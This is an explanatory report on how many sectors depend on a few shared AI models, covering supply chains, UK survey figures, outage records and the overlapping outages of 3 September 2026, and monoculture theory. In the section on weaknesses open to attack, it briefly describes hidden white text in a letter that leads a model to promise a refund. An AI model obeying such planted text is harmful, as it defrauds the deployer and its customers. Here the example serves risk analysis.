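# Failures of AI models that many sectors share, and the lack of research on predicting and limiting them

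## How many sectors came to depend on a few AI models

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on very broad data, usually including a large part of the public internet, and that developers then use in many different applications. Policy writers often call it "general-purpose AI". The same model can summarise a patient's notes, draft a letter to a bank's customer and correct a programmer's code. Earlier machine-learning systems mostly did one job each. A bank that wanted to catch card fraud would train a model on its own card records, and if the model was poor, the harm fell on that bank and its customers.

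Thousands of organisations in unrelated lines of work can now send their tasks to the same foundation model, run by one company. If that model stops working or begins to give wrong answers, the failure can affect all of them at about the same time. A part whose failure disrupts the whole system, such as the only bridge to an island, is what engineers call a *single point of failure*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 96 experts, listed single points of failure among the risks of general-purpose AI and said there was little research on predicting or mitigating them. That claim is hard to judge without knowing how the dependence comes about and how large it is.

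### The chain behind one letter

Suppose a mid-sized bank gets several hundred written complaints a day. It buys a software company's tool that drafts replies for staff to check. The software company has not trained its own model. Its program adds instructions about the bank's rules and tone to each complaint and sends everything to a model provider through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program can request work from another. The provider's model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips that another company designed. A few seconds later the draft comes back through the API, and a clerk reads it, changes a sentence and sends it.

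A *provider* is a company that develops a model or serves it to others. A *deployer* is any organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work, so the software company and the bank are both deployers.

The bank's only contract for this work is with the company that sold it the tool. It may not know whose model writes the drafts, let alone whose data centre the model runs in. A hospital uses a different tool, from a different software company, to write discharge letters. If both tools call the same model, the bank and the hospital share a dependency that neither would find in its own list of suppliers.

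Companies often occupy several places in the chain at once. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's chips and in Amazon's data centres, and also uses Google-designed chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude to their cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest of the payment to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), an account of Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In the filing, Anthropic describes the three companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

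If the bank buys its model and its ordinary computing through one cloud account, a failure at the cloud company can take away both. Even if the bank signs up with two model providers for safety, both may run in the same cloud.

Deployers also see little of what their AI providers do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, run an AI Consortium with members from industry. One of its workshops has been studying reliance on a small number of AI providers, models and infrastructure. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the workshop is looking at cases where firms have limited information about a model's design, changes in its performance and the provider's update schedule. A bank in that position cannot easily assess its risk, because the model may have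 changed since the bank last assessed it.

### Why few companies supply the models

A leading model is expensive to train, but each additional query costs very little to answer. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving a query and q the number of queries, the average cost of a query is F/q + c. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per query to run. A provider that answers 10 billion queries spends an average of 11 cents on each, while one that answers 100 billion spends 2 cents. In this example, a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's queries must charge more than five times the leader's break-even price, or lose money until it grows.

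Using an existing model is also cheaper than training one. Almost any bank will pay a few cents for each draft letter rather than hire researchers, rent thousands of chips and train its own model, which would probably write worse letters. Cloud companies make the choice easier because their customers can add a model to an account they already have.

Anthropic's filing gives an idea of how much a provider must now commit to spend on computing capacity. Hindustan Times reports that the company has promised Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by the end of 2036, and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The total of $269.4 billion is nearly six years of Anthropic's sales at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when it sold $11.6 billion. These commitments don't measure F exactly, because the capacity presumably serves customers' queries as well as training new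 models. But Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity, so the commitments work like a fixed cost, and few companies can take on one of that size.

High fixed costs explain why there are few providers, but several still compete. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines no longer depends on the developer's service staying up, but it shares any flaws in the model with everyone else who downloaded it.

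### What the British regulators counted

Some of the most detailed figures on this dependence come from British finance. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI and machine learning in the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that 86% of the 196 firms sampled used AI. The share was 58% in 2022.

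Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) gives two cautions about the survey. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed after 2024, which may account for some of the growth. Most of the detailed findings also come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, so they describe those firms and not the whole sector.

The earlier figures for outside supply come from a news report by Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The earlier figures for the largest providers come from the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). "High materiality" is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters.

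| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all reported AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI systems | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

The third row matters most. In 2024, outside suppliers provided 35% of the important systems and 33% of all systems. Two years later, their share of the important systems was 14 percentage points higher than their share of all systems. Among the firms that answered, bought-in AI has shifted towards work where failures would be most serious.

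That finding is based on a small share of systems, however. Wraight reports that firms rated only about 7% of their systems as high materiality in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. So roughly 4% of reported systems were both highly material and supplied from outside. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most AI also accounted for 62% of all high-materiality systems. A few large institutions could have produced much of the jump from 35% to 53% through their own purchases or by changing how they rate their systems.

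The 2026 figures for the largest providers are shares of reported relationships between firms and suppliers, so a bank's abandoned pilot and its fraud checks may each count once. The combined 54% share of the top three model providers shows only that the largest holds at least 18% of the relationships, not that most of British finance depends on any one of them. For cloud and computing, the same calculation gives at least 26%. By these measures, the firms have more overlap in their cloud and computing providers than in their model providers. The four companies that the UK Treasury has so far designated as critical third parties are all cloud companies.

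A shared supplier's failure does less damage if its customers can switch quickly. The firms classified many of the cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested exit plans. An exit plan sets out how a firm would move its work elsewhere if a supplier failed or a contract ended. The imaginary bank might have one that names a second model provider. Until the bank runs a week of real complaints through the second model, it won't know whether that model's letters are good enough to send or whether the software company's tool will work with the model.

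Firms also understand the AI systems they buy much less well than those they build. According to Wraight, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Legal 500 notes that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms for highly material third-party systems. Some 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern at the time of the survey, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

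### Outside finance, and outside the reach of surveys

Figures for other sectors are rougher. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, polled 500 US executives in 2026. According to the poll, as reported in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day, and 27% relied on AI vendors for nearly all of their operations. The poll covers businesses in general, so its results can't be compared directly with those for a single sector such as British finance. "Stop functioning properly" could mean anything from a few hours of slower work to a closed factory, and Zapier has some commercial interest in the topic. The 47% figure suggests that many executives are worried, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a vendor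 shut off its service.

Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that when Anthropic was ordered in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models, it could comply in time only by switching those models off for everyone. He said teams that had planned for the loss of any model or vendor barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. This is one supplier's recollection, and it includes no count of the teams affected. If he is right, customers who relied equally on the same model were disrupted to very different degrees because some were better prepared, which market-share figures do not measure.

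Central banks have begun to describe this dependence as a concern for the whole economy. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) says that heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" raises operational risk for both private firms and public authorities. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England links recent advances in AI to deeper interconnections across finance "through common technologies and providers". Both are judgements by people who see a good deal of confidential data, but neither passage includes an estimate of how much of the economy relies on any one model. The providers the ECB refers to might not be AI companies.

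Surveys of this kind could hardly supply such a number, because a firm can report only the suppliers it knows about. The bank in the example would list the software company that sold it the complaints tool, but might leave out the model provider two steps up the supply chain. The survey can therefore miss the dependence the bank shares with the hospital. Financial regulators also survey financial firms, not hospitals. To learn whether one fault would reach both a bank and a hospital, someone would have to match their answers down to the model, and preferably the version, and know what each organisation does when the model is unavailable.

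A model with a high market share is therefore a single point of failure only if work stops or goes wrong without it and people can't quickly bring in a substitute. The British survey gives good evidence of concentration and, through the untested exit plans, some evidence about substitutes, but how much work would stop is mostly a guess.

### The claim about missing research

The interim version of the first *International AI Safety Report*, from May 2024, already listed market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It mainly described the hazard that a flaw in a dominant model could disrupt several critical sectors at once. Bengio's foreword to the full report of January 2025 explains that the text was restructured to highlight evidence gaps and the main challenges for policymakers. The remark about the lack of research on predicting and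 mitigating such failures is part of that effort. A field could make progress on either prediction or mitigation while neglecting the other. Backup systems, for instance, can limit the damage from a failure that nobody predicted.

"Little research" is also a weaker claim than "no research", and it describes the literature as of 5 December 2024, when the writing period ended. Work from 2025 and 2026 could have made the claim outdated, even if it was correct when written.

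The second edition, published in February 2026, has no chapter on market concentration and single points of failure, which was one of six chapters on systemic risks in the 2025 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and the new edition has only two chapters on systemic risks, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy. In place of the chapter on shared failures, it warns more generally that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They also include a chapter on building societal resilience. They say they narrowed the scope to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Dropping the chapter was therefore an editorial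 decision about coverage, not evidence that researchers had closed the gap in the thirteen months between the two editions.

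## The kinds of failure a shared model can have

A shared model can fail its deployers in at least five ways. In an *outage*, the model doesn't answer, or answers too slowly to be useful. In a *withdrawal of access*, the model still works but the provider stops serving it to some or all customers. A *silent change* alters the model's behaviour without producing an error message, and the provider may not announce it. A *common error* is a mistake that the model makes on the same kind of case wherever deployers use it. A *weakness open to attack* is a flaw that someone can exploit against one deployer after another.

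The categories overlap, since an attacker may cause an outage and an unannounced update may introduce a shared error. They are still worth separating because a spare model from another provider works well during an outage but is almost useless against a mistake nobody has noticed.

### Outages

An outage is the easiest failure to notice. The clerk at the bank clicks a button and no draft appears, or the software company's program receives an error code. The clerk and the company both know within minutes that something is wrong, but not why. If the company has already connected its tool to a second provider, it can send the complaints there until the first recovers. Otherwise the clerks write the letters themselves, which works for a morning if the bank still employs enough people who can do it.

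Many outages are partial, so one customer of a provider can lose service while another keeps it. For about three hours on 18 November 2025, people had trouble reaching the ChatGPT website, but the mobile apps and the API kept working. OpenAI (2025) traced the errors to a faulty configuration that an outside networking company had rolled out. The outage could have cut off a bank whose staff used ChatGPT through the website, but it would not have affected a bank whose software called the API.

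One fault can also look like several. On the night of 2 June 2026, a configuration change used up computing capacity that several OpenAI products shared. According to OpenAI (2026), some API customers waited longer for answers, Codex (the company's coding tool) wrongly rejected requests with a "too many requests" error, and ChatGPT users had trouble logging in. Customers who compared these problems would have had little reason to suspect a single cause.

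A shared model can become unavailable because of a fault in the provider's application, the software that passes work between models, the login system, the network or the underlying cloud. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at the internet-measurement company Ookla, calls AI "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone" in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), because customers are exposed to both the cloud company's failures and the AI provider's own. If the cloud works 99.9% of the time, the provider's own systems work 99.5% of the time, and the two fail independently, the model is available about 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995). In a 30-day month, the customer loses about 4.3 hours of access, of which the cloud accounts for about 43 minutes.

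### Counting disruptions from users' complaints

Ookla has tried to measure how often people have trouble with AI services. It analysed 3.72 million US reports made over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. The reports concerned four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and the Amazon and Microsoft clouds. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its own median daily number of reports for the whole period.

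By this definition, the four AI services had 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla counted two days if two services had trouble on the same date, so the maximum for four services over a 90-day quarter is 360. The latest figure is about 14% of that. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

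Claude's 39 disruption days are probably partly due to how Ookla set the threshold. Claude drew almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025, and reports then rose as more people adopted it. With the days sorted from fewest reports to most, the median is the 236th. If the early days are the lowest, the median is the 41st lowest of the other 276, so it is one of the quieter days after mid-July. Ookla in effect compared Claude's reports in early 2026 with a normal day from when Claude probably had far fewer users. If the number of users had grown twelvefold since that day, and people complained at the same rate, every ordinary day would count as a disruption. With less growth, a minor fault could still be enough to make a day count as one.

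But Claude accounts for only part of the increase. The other three services had a combined 12 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026. All four together had six a year earlier, so the count for the other three at least doubled, though from a small number.

ChatGPT has the opposite problem, because a service that draws many reports on a normal day needs a very large number to reach ten times its median. It had only two disruption days that quarter, yet over the whole period it accounted for four of the five largest spikes among the AI services, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. Ranking services by disruption days is therefore a poor guide to how many people each service's failures affected.

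User reports also miss much of the dependence of banks and hospitals on AI models. A clerk whose drafting tool stops working will ring the IT desk or the software company, and may not know that the tool relies on Claude or ChatGPT. Ookla's figures are reasonable evidence that the public had more trouble with AI services in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they don't measure the failure rate of any model or the number of organisations that had to stop work.

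### Withdrawal of access

Customers learn of a withdrawal at once, or in advance if the provider gives notice, but the model may never come back. The bank can let complaints pile up for an afternoon during an outage, but after a withdrawal it may have to move to another provider's model for good. The first provider's spare data centres don't help, because the model was withdrawn deliberately.

In the episode that Karstens recalled, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and then suspended it, so a restriction on foreign nationals also cut off customers it did not apply to. The suspension turned out to be temporary. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, lists Fable 5 among the models returning errors on 3 September, so it was back in service by then. On the day of the suspension, though, a deployer would have had to guess whether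 to wait or switch to another model.

OpenAI gave longer warning to Cursor, a coding tool that relies on models from several providers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November. Nearly eleven weeks is enough to test a substitute. But Cursor's customers could not have predicted this from OpenAI's outage record, because the cause was a change of ownership. They would also lose one of their fallbacks for when another provider has an outage.

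### Failures without an error message

Silent changes don't trigger the usual alarms because every request still succeeds. Suppose a provider adjusts its model to sound warmer, and the bank's draft letters begin to apologise in words that admit fault. The software company's monitoring still shows normal response times. A clerk may sense after a week or two that the letters read differently, or the bank may find out months later from its compensation bill. The bank would find out much sooner if someone sent the model the same set of old complaints every day and compared the replies.

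A backup triggered by errors from the main model will not take over here, because the main model returns no error. Once somebody has noticed the change, the bank can switch to a second provider's model. It can also return to the earlier version of the first model, whose behavior it already knows, if its provider still offers that version.

A shared error can be present from the first day. Suppose a model assumes the American date order and reads 4/9/2026 as 9 April when a British customer means 4 September. A bank using the model miscalculates how long a complaint has been waiting, and a hospital using it puts the wrong day for a follow-up scan in a discharge letter. Neither is likely to connect its problem with the other's. The error is also intermittent, because the model can confuse the two orders only for dates up to the 12th of a month, so a spot check on letters about 20 September would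 find nothing wrong.

The person who finds such an error is usually someone who has the right answer from another source, such as the customer who wrote the date or the patient who turns up for the scan. Finding the error can take days or years. A second model helps if it reads the date correctly and somebody compares the two answers. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement will make the clerk more confident in the wrong date.

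An attacker may well be the first to know about a weakness that can be exploited. Someone might discover that a line of white text at the foot of a letter, invisible to the clerk, makes the model promise a refund in its draft. If the trick works because of the model rather than the bank's instructions, it will also work on other deployers, and the attacker can practise on a small firm before trying a large one. The deployers may learn of it only after they have paid out. Switching to a second model stops the attack if that model ignores the hidden text, but the attacker can test the second model too.

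An attacker also chooses when to exploit a weakness. Years without an incident are therefore less reassuring about attacks than about outages, because the weakness may be undiscovered, or someone may have found it and be waiting.

### Common cause and cascade

A failure can reach many organisations by two routes. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause directly makes several parts fail, as when a power cut closes two pharmacies on the same street. In a *cascade*, one part's failure causes the next. If one pharmacy closes, for example, its customers may crowd into the other and empty its shelves, so that it has to close too.

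The same outage can count as a cascade or a common-cause failure, depending on which parts are compared. When a provider's model goes down, the failure passes to the software company's tool and then to the bank, which is a cascade along the supply chain. Between the bank and the hospital, it is a common-cause failure, because both lost the same model and neither one's failure caused the other's.

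The two routes call for different precautions. Organisations can protect themselves against a common cause by using suppliers that have as little as possible in common. That is no protection if the surviving supplier then receives more work than it can handle. Say provider A normally handles L_A requests a second and provider B handles L_B, and B has capacity for C_B. If A fails and a fraction f of its requests moves to B, then B is overloaded when

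L_B + f × L_A > C_B.

If each provider receives 100 requests a second and B can handle 120, B is overloaded once more than a fifth of A's requests move to it. A backup plan that is sensible for one bank can therefore be dangerous when everyone adopts it. The more of A's customers have software that switches to B automatically, the larger f becomes and the faster the requests arrive.

The attempt to recover can also prolong a failure. On 23 July 2026, maintenance on the network of one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers went wrong and disrupted traffic into and out of one region from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m. OpenAI (2026) reported that the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a network with requests, then caused a second wave of disruption. The last services recovered at about 2:26 p.m., so the second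 wave added up to about three hours to the incident. The defences may have mistaken the returning traffic for an attack, in which case the second wave was a cascade from the first.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, services from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI began to fail within 80 minutes of one another. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, belongs to SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. The times below are in US Pacific time and come from a WIRED report and Pulsetic's copies of status notices from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's notices are in the Pulsetic record already mentioned, and OpenAI's are in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

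| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Anthropic begins to report errors in Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 |
| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 6:50 | Anthropic adds older models to its list: Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 |
| 7:43 | A routing error begins to shut some users out of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix for the routing error in place |
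| 8:25 | Among Anthropic's models, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still return errors |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 10:05 | xAI closes its incident |

The outages affected deployers as well as individual users. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports errors in Anthropic's API, its coding tool Claude Code, and xAI's APIs for the eastern and western United States. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes according to xAI's record.

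Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT from around the world, its highest total for a ChatGPT outage in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. On Pulsetic, another monitoring site, reports about OpenAI peaked at 11 an hour and reports about Claude at 185, so the two sites gave very different impressions of the morning. Complaints about Google's Gemini also rose on Downdetector, although Google confirmed no general outage. Some of the people who complained may have had a problem that Google never acknowledged, and others may have blamed the wrong company.

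The companies' own explanations were short. SpaceX said that an outage at its "Memphis compute center" had affected Grok, and it apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). It did not name the partners or say what caused the outage. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue for its errors and declined to comment to WIRED. OpenAI blamed the routing error, a fault in how its systems direct requests. The companies made these statements in the first two days, and OpenAI later added a write-up to its incident page.

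A failure at one of the big cloud or network companies does not appear to have been the common cause of the outages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

The Memphis fault is a better candidate, at least for Grok and Claude. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and Claude's errors started within minutes of Grok's. Only some Claude models had errors, and Claude recovered while Grok was still down. Losing one site could plausibly have this effect, because Anthropic also runs its models on capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a bad network setting inside Anthropic could have produced the same pattern, and neither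 company has publicly confirmed a link. The evidence for a link is the contract, the timing and an apology to unnamed partners. It doesn't establish the cause, but it is strong enough that a deployer choosing a backup for Claude should allow for the possibility.

The suggestion about OpenAI is weaker still. ITPro reports that some users on X suspected that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. Something similar may have happened in June 2024. According to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024), a surge in requests pushed the AI search service Perplexity over capacity on a day when ChatGPT was down, though the surge alone isn't enough to tell where the extra users came from.

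OpenAI's explanation is evidence against the overload theory. The company gave a specific technical cause and a start time to the minute, and it did not mention extra traffic in its statement to WIRED. A surge could conceivably expose a routing fault, but that is speculation. The routing error may not account for the whole disruption, because OpenAI dated its fix to 8:17 but did not close the incident until 9:55, and Xinhua describes a further period of errors in ChatGPT and Codex after the routing error. OpenAI's request counts would do much to settle whether overload was the cause. If people were moving over from Claude and Grok, the counts should have climbed after 6:30, before anything broke at 7:43.

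The overlap could also be a coincidence. While the services were still down, Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. How unusual depends heavily on how often each one fails. If each has serious trouble on one day in 30, independently of the others, all three will have it on the same day about once in 30³ = 27,000 days, or 74 years. If each has it on one day in 10, they will all have it on the same day about once in 1,000 days, or less than three years. Claude had 39 disruption days in one quarter by Ookla's generous count, so the higher rate is not absurd. However, outages that overlap within the same few hours are rarer than outages on the same date. The timing is a good reason to look for a link, but it can't establish whether there is one or what it is.

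If both suggestions are right, a fault in one data centre led to a common-cause failure in Grok and Claude and then to a cascade into ChatGPT. If neither is, the three services failed on the same morning for unrelated reasons. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* observes that separate failures in the same few hours can do much the same damage as a shared one. The difference therefore matters little to a deployer during the outages, but it matters a great deal afterwards, when the deployer has to decide how likely a repeat is and which provider to add. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't assess their risk accurately when several providers fail together and no one has clearly established a common cause.

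The best-supported cascade of the day was further down the supply chain, at Cursor, which blamed its problems on the failures at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia. The bank in the earlier example could have been in the same position if its tool used one of the affected Claude models and had Grok as the backup, because both were failing for much of the morning. OpenAI's API might have been a better backup, since IBTimes Australia lists 15 affected parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex but does not list the API. If the Memphis explanation is right, the bank would have needed to know about a data-centre lease between two companies it had no contract with to choose well between those two backups.

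## When sharing one model makes harm worse, and when it does not

The worry about shared models draws on a comparison with farming. A farmer who plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one blight, while a farmer who plants five varieties will probably lose only part of the crop. Computer-security specialists took up the comparison long before foundation models existed. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which by one market estimate made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that computer worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread fast because nearly every machine had the same weaknesses. A second Windows server protects an office against a broken disk but not against a worm that can infect every Windows machine.

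The trade association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft, though it said the authors reached their conclusions independently. The report set off a heated debate, partly about whether software monocultures existed. Geer (2003) continued the farming comparison in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, noting that single-crop fields need ever more energy and fertiliser.

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the same condition in decision-making: many organisations rely on the same algorithm or model, or on very similar ones. The argument that this is dangerous runs as follows:

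1. Many deployers use the same model.
2. A fault in that model reaches all of them.
3. Failures that happen together do more harm than the same number of failures spread out.
4. So sharing a model adds to the risk.

The conclusion also requires that the shared model fail about as often as separate models would have, an assumption people rarely state.

### How far a fault reaches

The British survey showed that many deployers share providers, but two customers of one provider may use different models. On 3 September 2026, some of Anthropic's models recovered well before others, so one hospital that relied on Claude could have been disrupted for much longer than another.

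How many users a fault affects also depends on the kind of fault. An outage affects everyone who calls the model while it is down. The date error in the earlier example affects a British hospital but not an American one, where people normally write the month first. It also doesn't affect a bank whose software rewrites every date in words before calling the model.

In some settings, other people's reactions limit how long a shared tendency lasts. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models make the shippers' decisions. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, including how prices, capacities and ratings responded. If everyone's favourite carrier fills up, the next shipper has to use another one, whereas a wrong date in a discharge letter triggers no such correction.

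### One hundred hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on an AI tool that fails on 1% of days. If each hospital has its own tool and the tools fail independently, an average of one hospital a day is without a working tool (100 × 0.01 = 1). The average is the same if all 100 hospitals share one tool, but then they all lose it on the same days.

| On any given day | 100 separate tools | One shared tool |
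|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that six or more fail | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

With separate tools, the chance that all 100 work on a given day is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. All 100 will practically never fail on the same day. The shared tool works at every hospital on 99 days in 100 and fails at every hospital on the other day.

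Whether one arrangement is worse than the other depends on H(k), the total harm when k hospitals fail on the same day, which the table does not show. If each failure does the same harm c regardless of the others, then H(k) = ck and the average harm is c a day in both cases. The date error roughly fits this description, because a patient who misses a scan over a wrong date is no worse off if a patient in another city misses one too.

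Emergency care is different. Suppose a hospital has to close its emergency department for the day when its tool fails. Each hospital normally receives 100 emergency patients a day and has room for five more, and ambulances can reach any of the others. When k hospitals close, 100k patients need a place and the rest have 5 × (100 − k) places to spare. The number of patients without a place is therefore

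H(k) = 100k − 5(100 − k) = 105k − 500,

or zero if that is negative. With four closures, everyone still gets care. With five, 25 people don't, and with all 100 closed, 10,000 don't. If we multiply each outcome by its probability and add up, the separate tools leave an average of 0.15 patients a day without care, or about one a week. The shared tool leaves an average of 100 a day, more than 600 times as many, although the average number of closures is the same.

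The same holds whenever no failures means no harm and each additional failure on the same day adds at least as much harm as the one before. With n hospitals, the harm from k failures, H(k), is then at most (k/n) × H(n). If each tool fails with probability p, the average number of failures is np, so the average harm is at most p × H(n). One shared tool causes exactly this average harm, so no other arrangement with the same failure rate can cause more harm on average.

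Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If the main cost is paying engineers to work out what went wrong, a hundred hospitals with the same fault need only one team, but they may need a hundred teams if their faults are all different.

Bank regulators face a similar problem. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over many kinds of asset, but if all banks do this in the same way, the same losses can make them fail together. Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and their colleagues modelled this in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. According to Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011), their work highlights that safer individual banks may make the whole financial system more dangerous. Similarly, each of the 100 hospitals may be right to buy the most reliable tool on the market, but as a group they may still be worse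 off because they all bought it.

So far we have assumed that the tool fails equally often whether or not the hospitals share it. That assumption doesn't hold when there are attackers, because they choose their targets. If finding a weakness costs an attacker £50,000 and each victim yields £2,000, the attack is profitable only when more than 25 deployers have the same weakness. Sharing a model then makes an attack more likely as well as more widespread.

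### Worse decisions without a breakdown

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a model can do harm even when nothing breaks. In the paper's setup, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same one. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the top candidate on its list who is still available.

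Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but gives the two firms worse hires in total if both use it than if both rely on their recruiters. Each firm still does better to buy the algorithm's ranking, whatever the other does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

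Take three candidates, Ann, Ben and Cal, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. One of the standard models of imperfect ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, gives each possible ranking the probability

φ⁻ᵈ / Z,

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the recruiters have an accuracy of 2, each extra wrong pair halves the probability. A recruiter then gets the whole order right 38% of the time and puts Ann first 57% of the time. If the algorithm has an accuracy of 2.2, it manages 41% and 60%. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

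| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

In both columns the algorithm is the better choice, so both firms buy the ranking and get 6.19 each. They would each have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters. If the shared ranking puts Ann last, neither firm hires her, but with separate recruiters the second firm may hire her after the first passes her over. Although the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, Ann ends up without a job 12.4% of the time when the firms share it, compared with 11.6% when they use their recruiters.

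The loss in this case is only about 0.2%, and it disappears once the algorithm's accuracy passes about 2.22. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4% and, with three firms and four candidates, a fall in each firm's average from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person's work is worth. In some of these cases, the firms end up with a net loss when they could have had a net gain.

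One of the two conditions is that the firm hiring second does better when the first used a less accurate ranking. The other is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on either list is still worth more on average than the second. Some common models of ranking don't meet this second condition. In one of them, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing makes no difference, so a firm should use the best ranking it can get. With 15 candidates and another kind of random error, a firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

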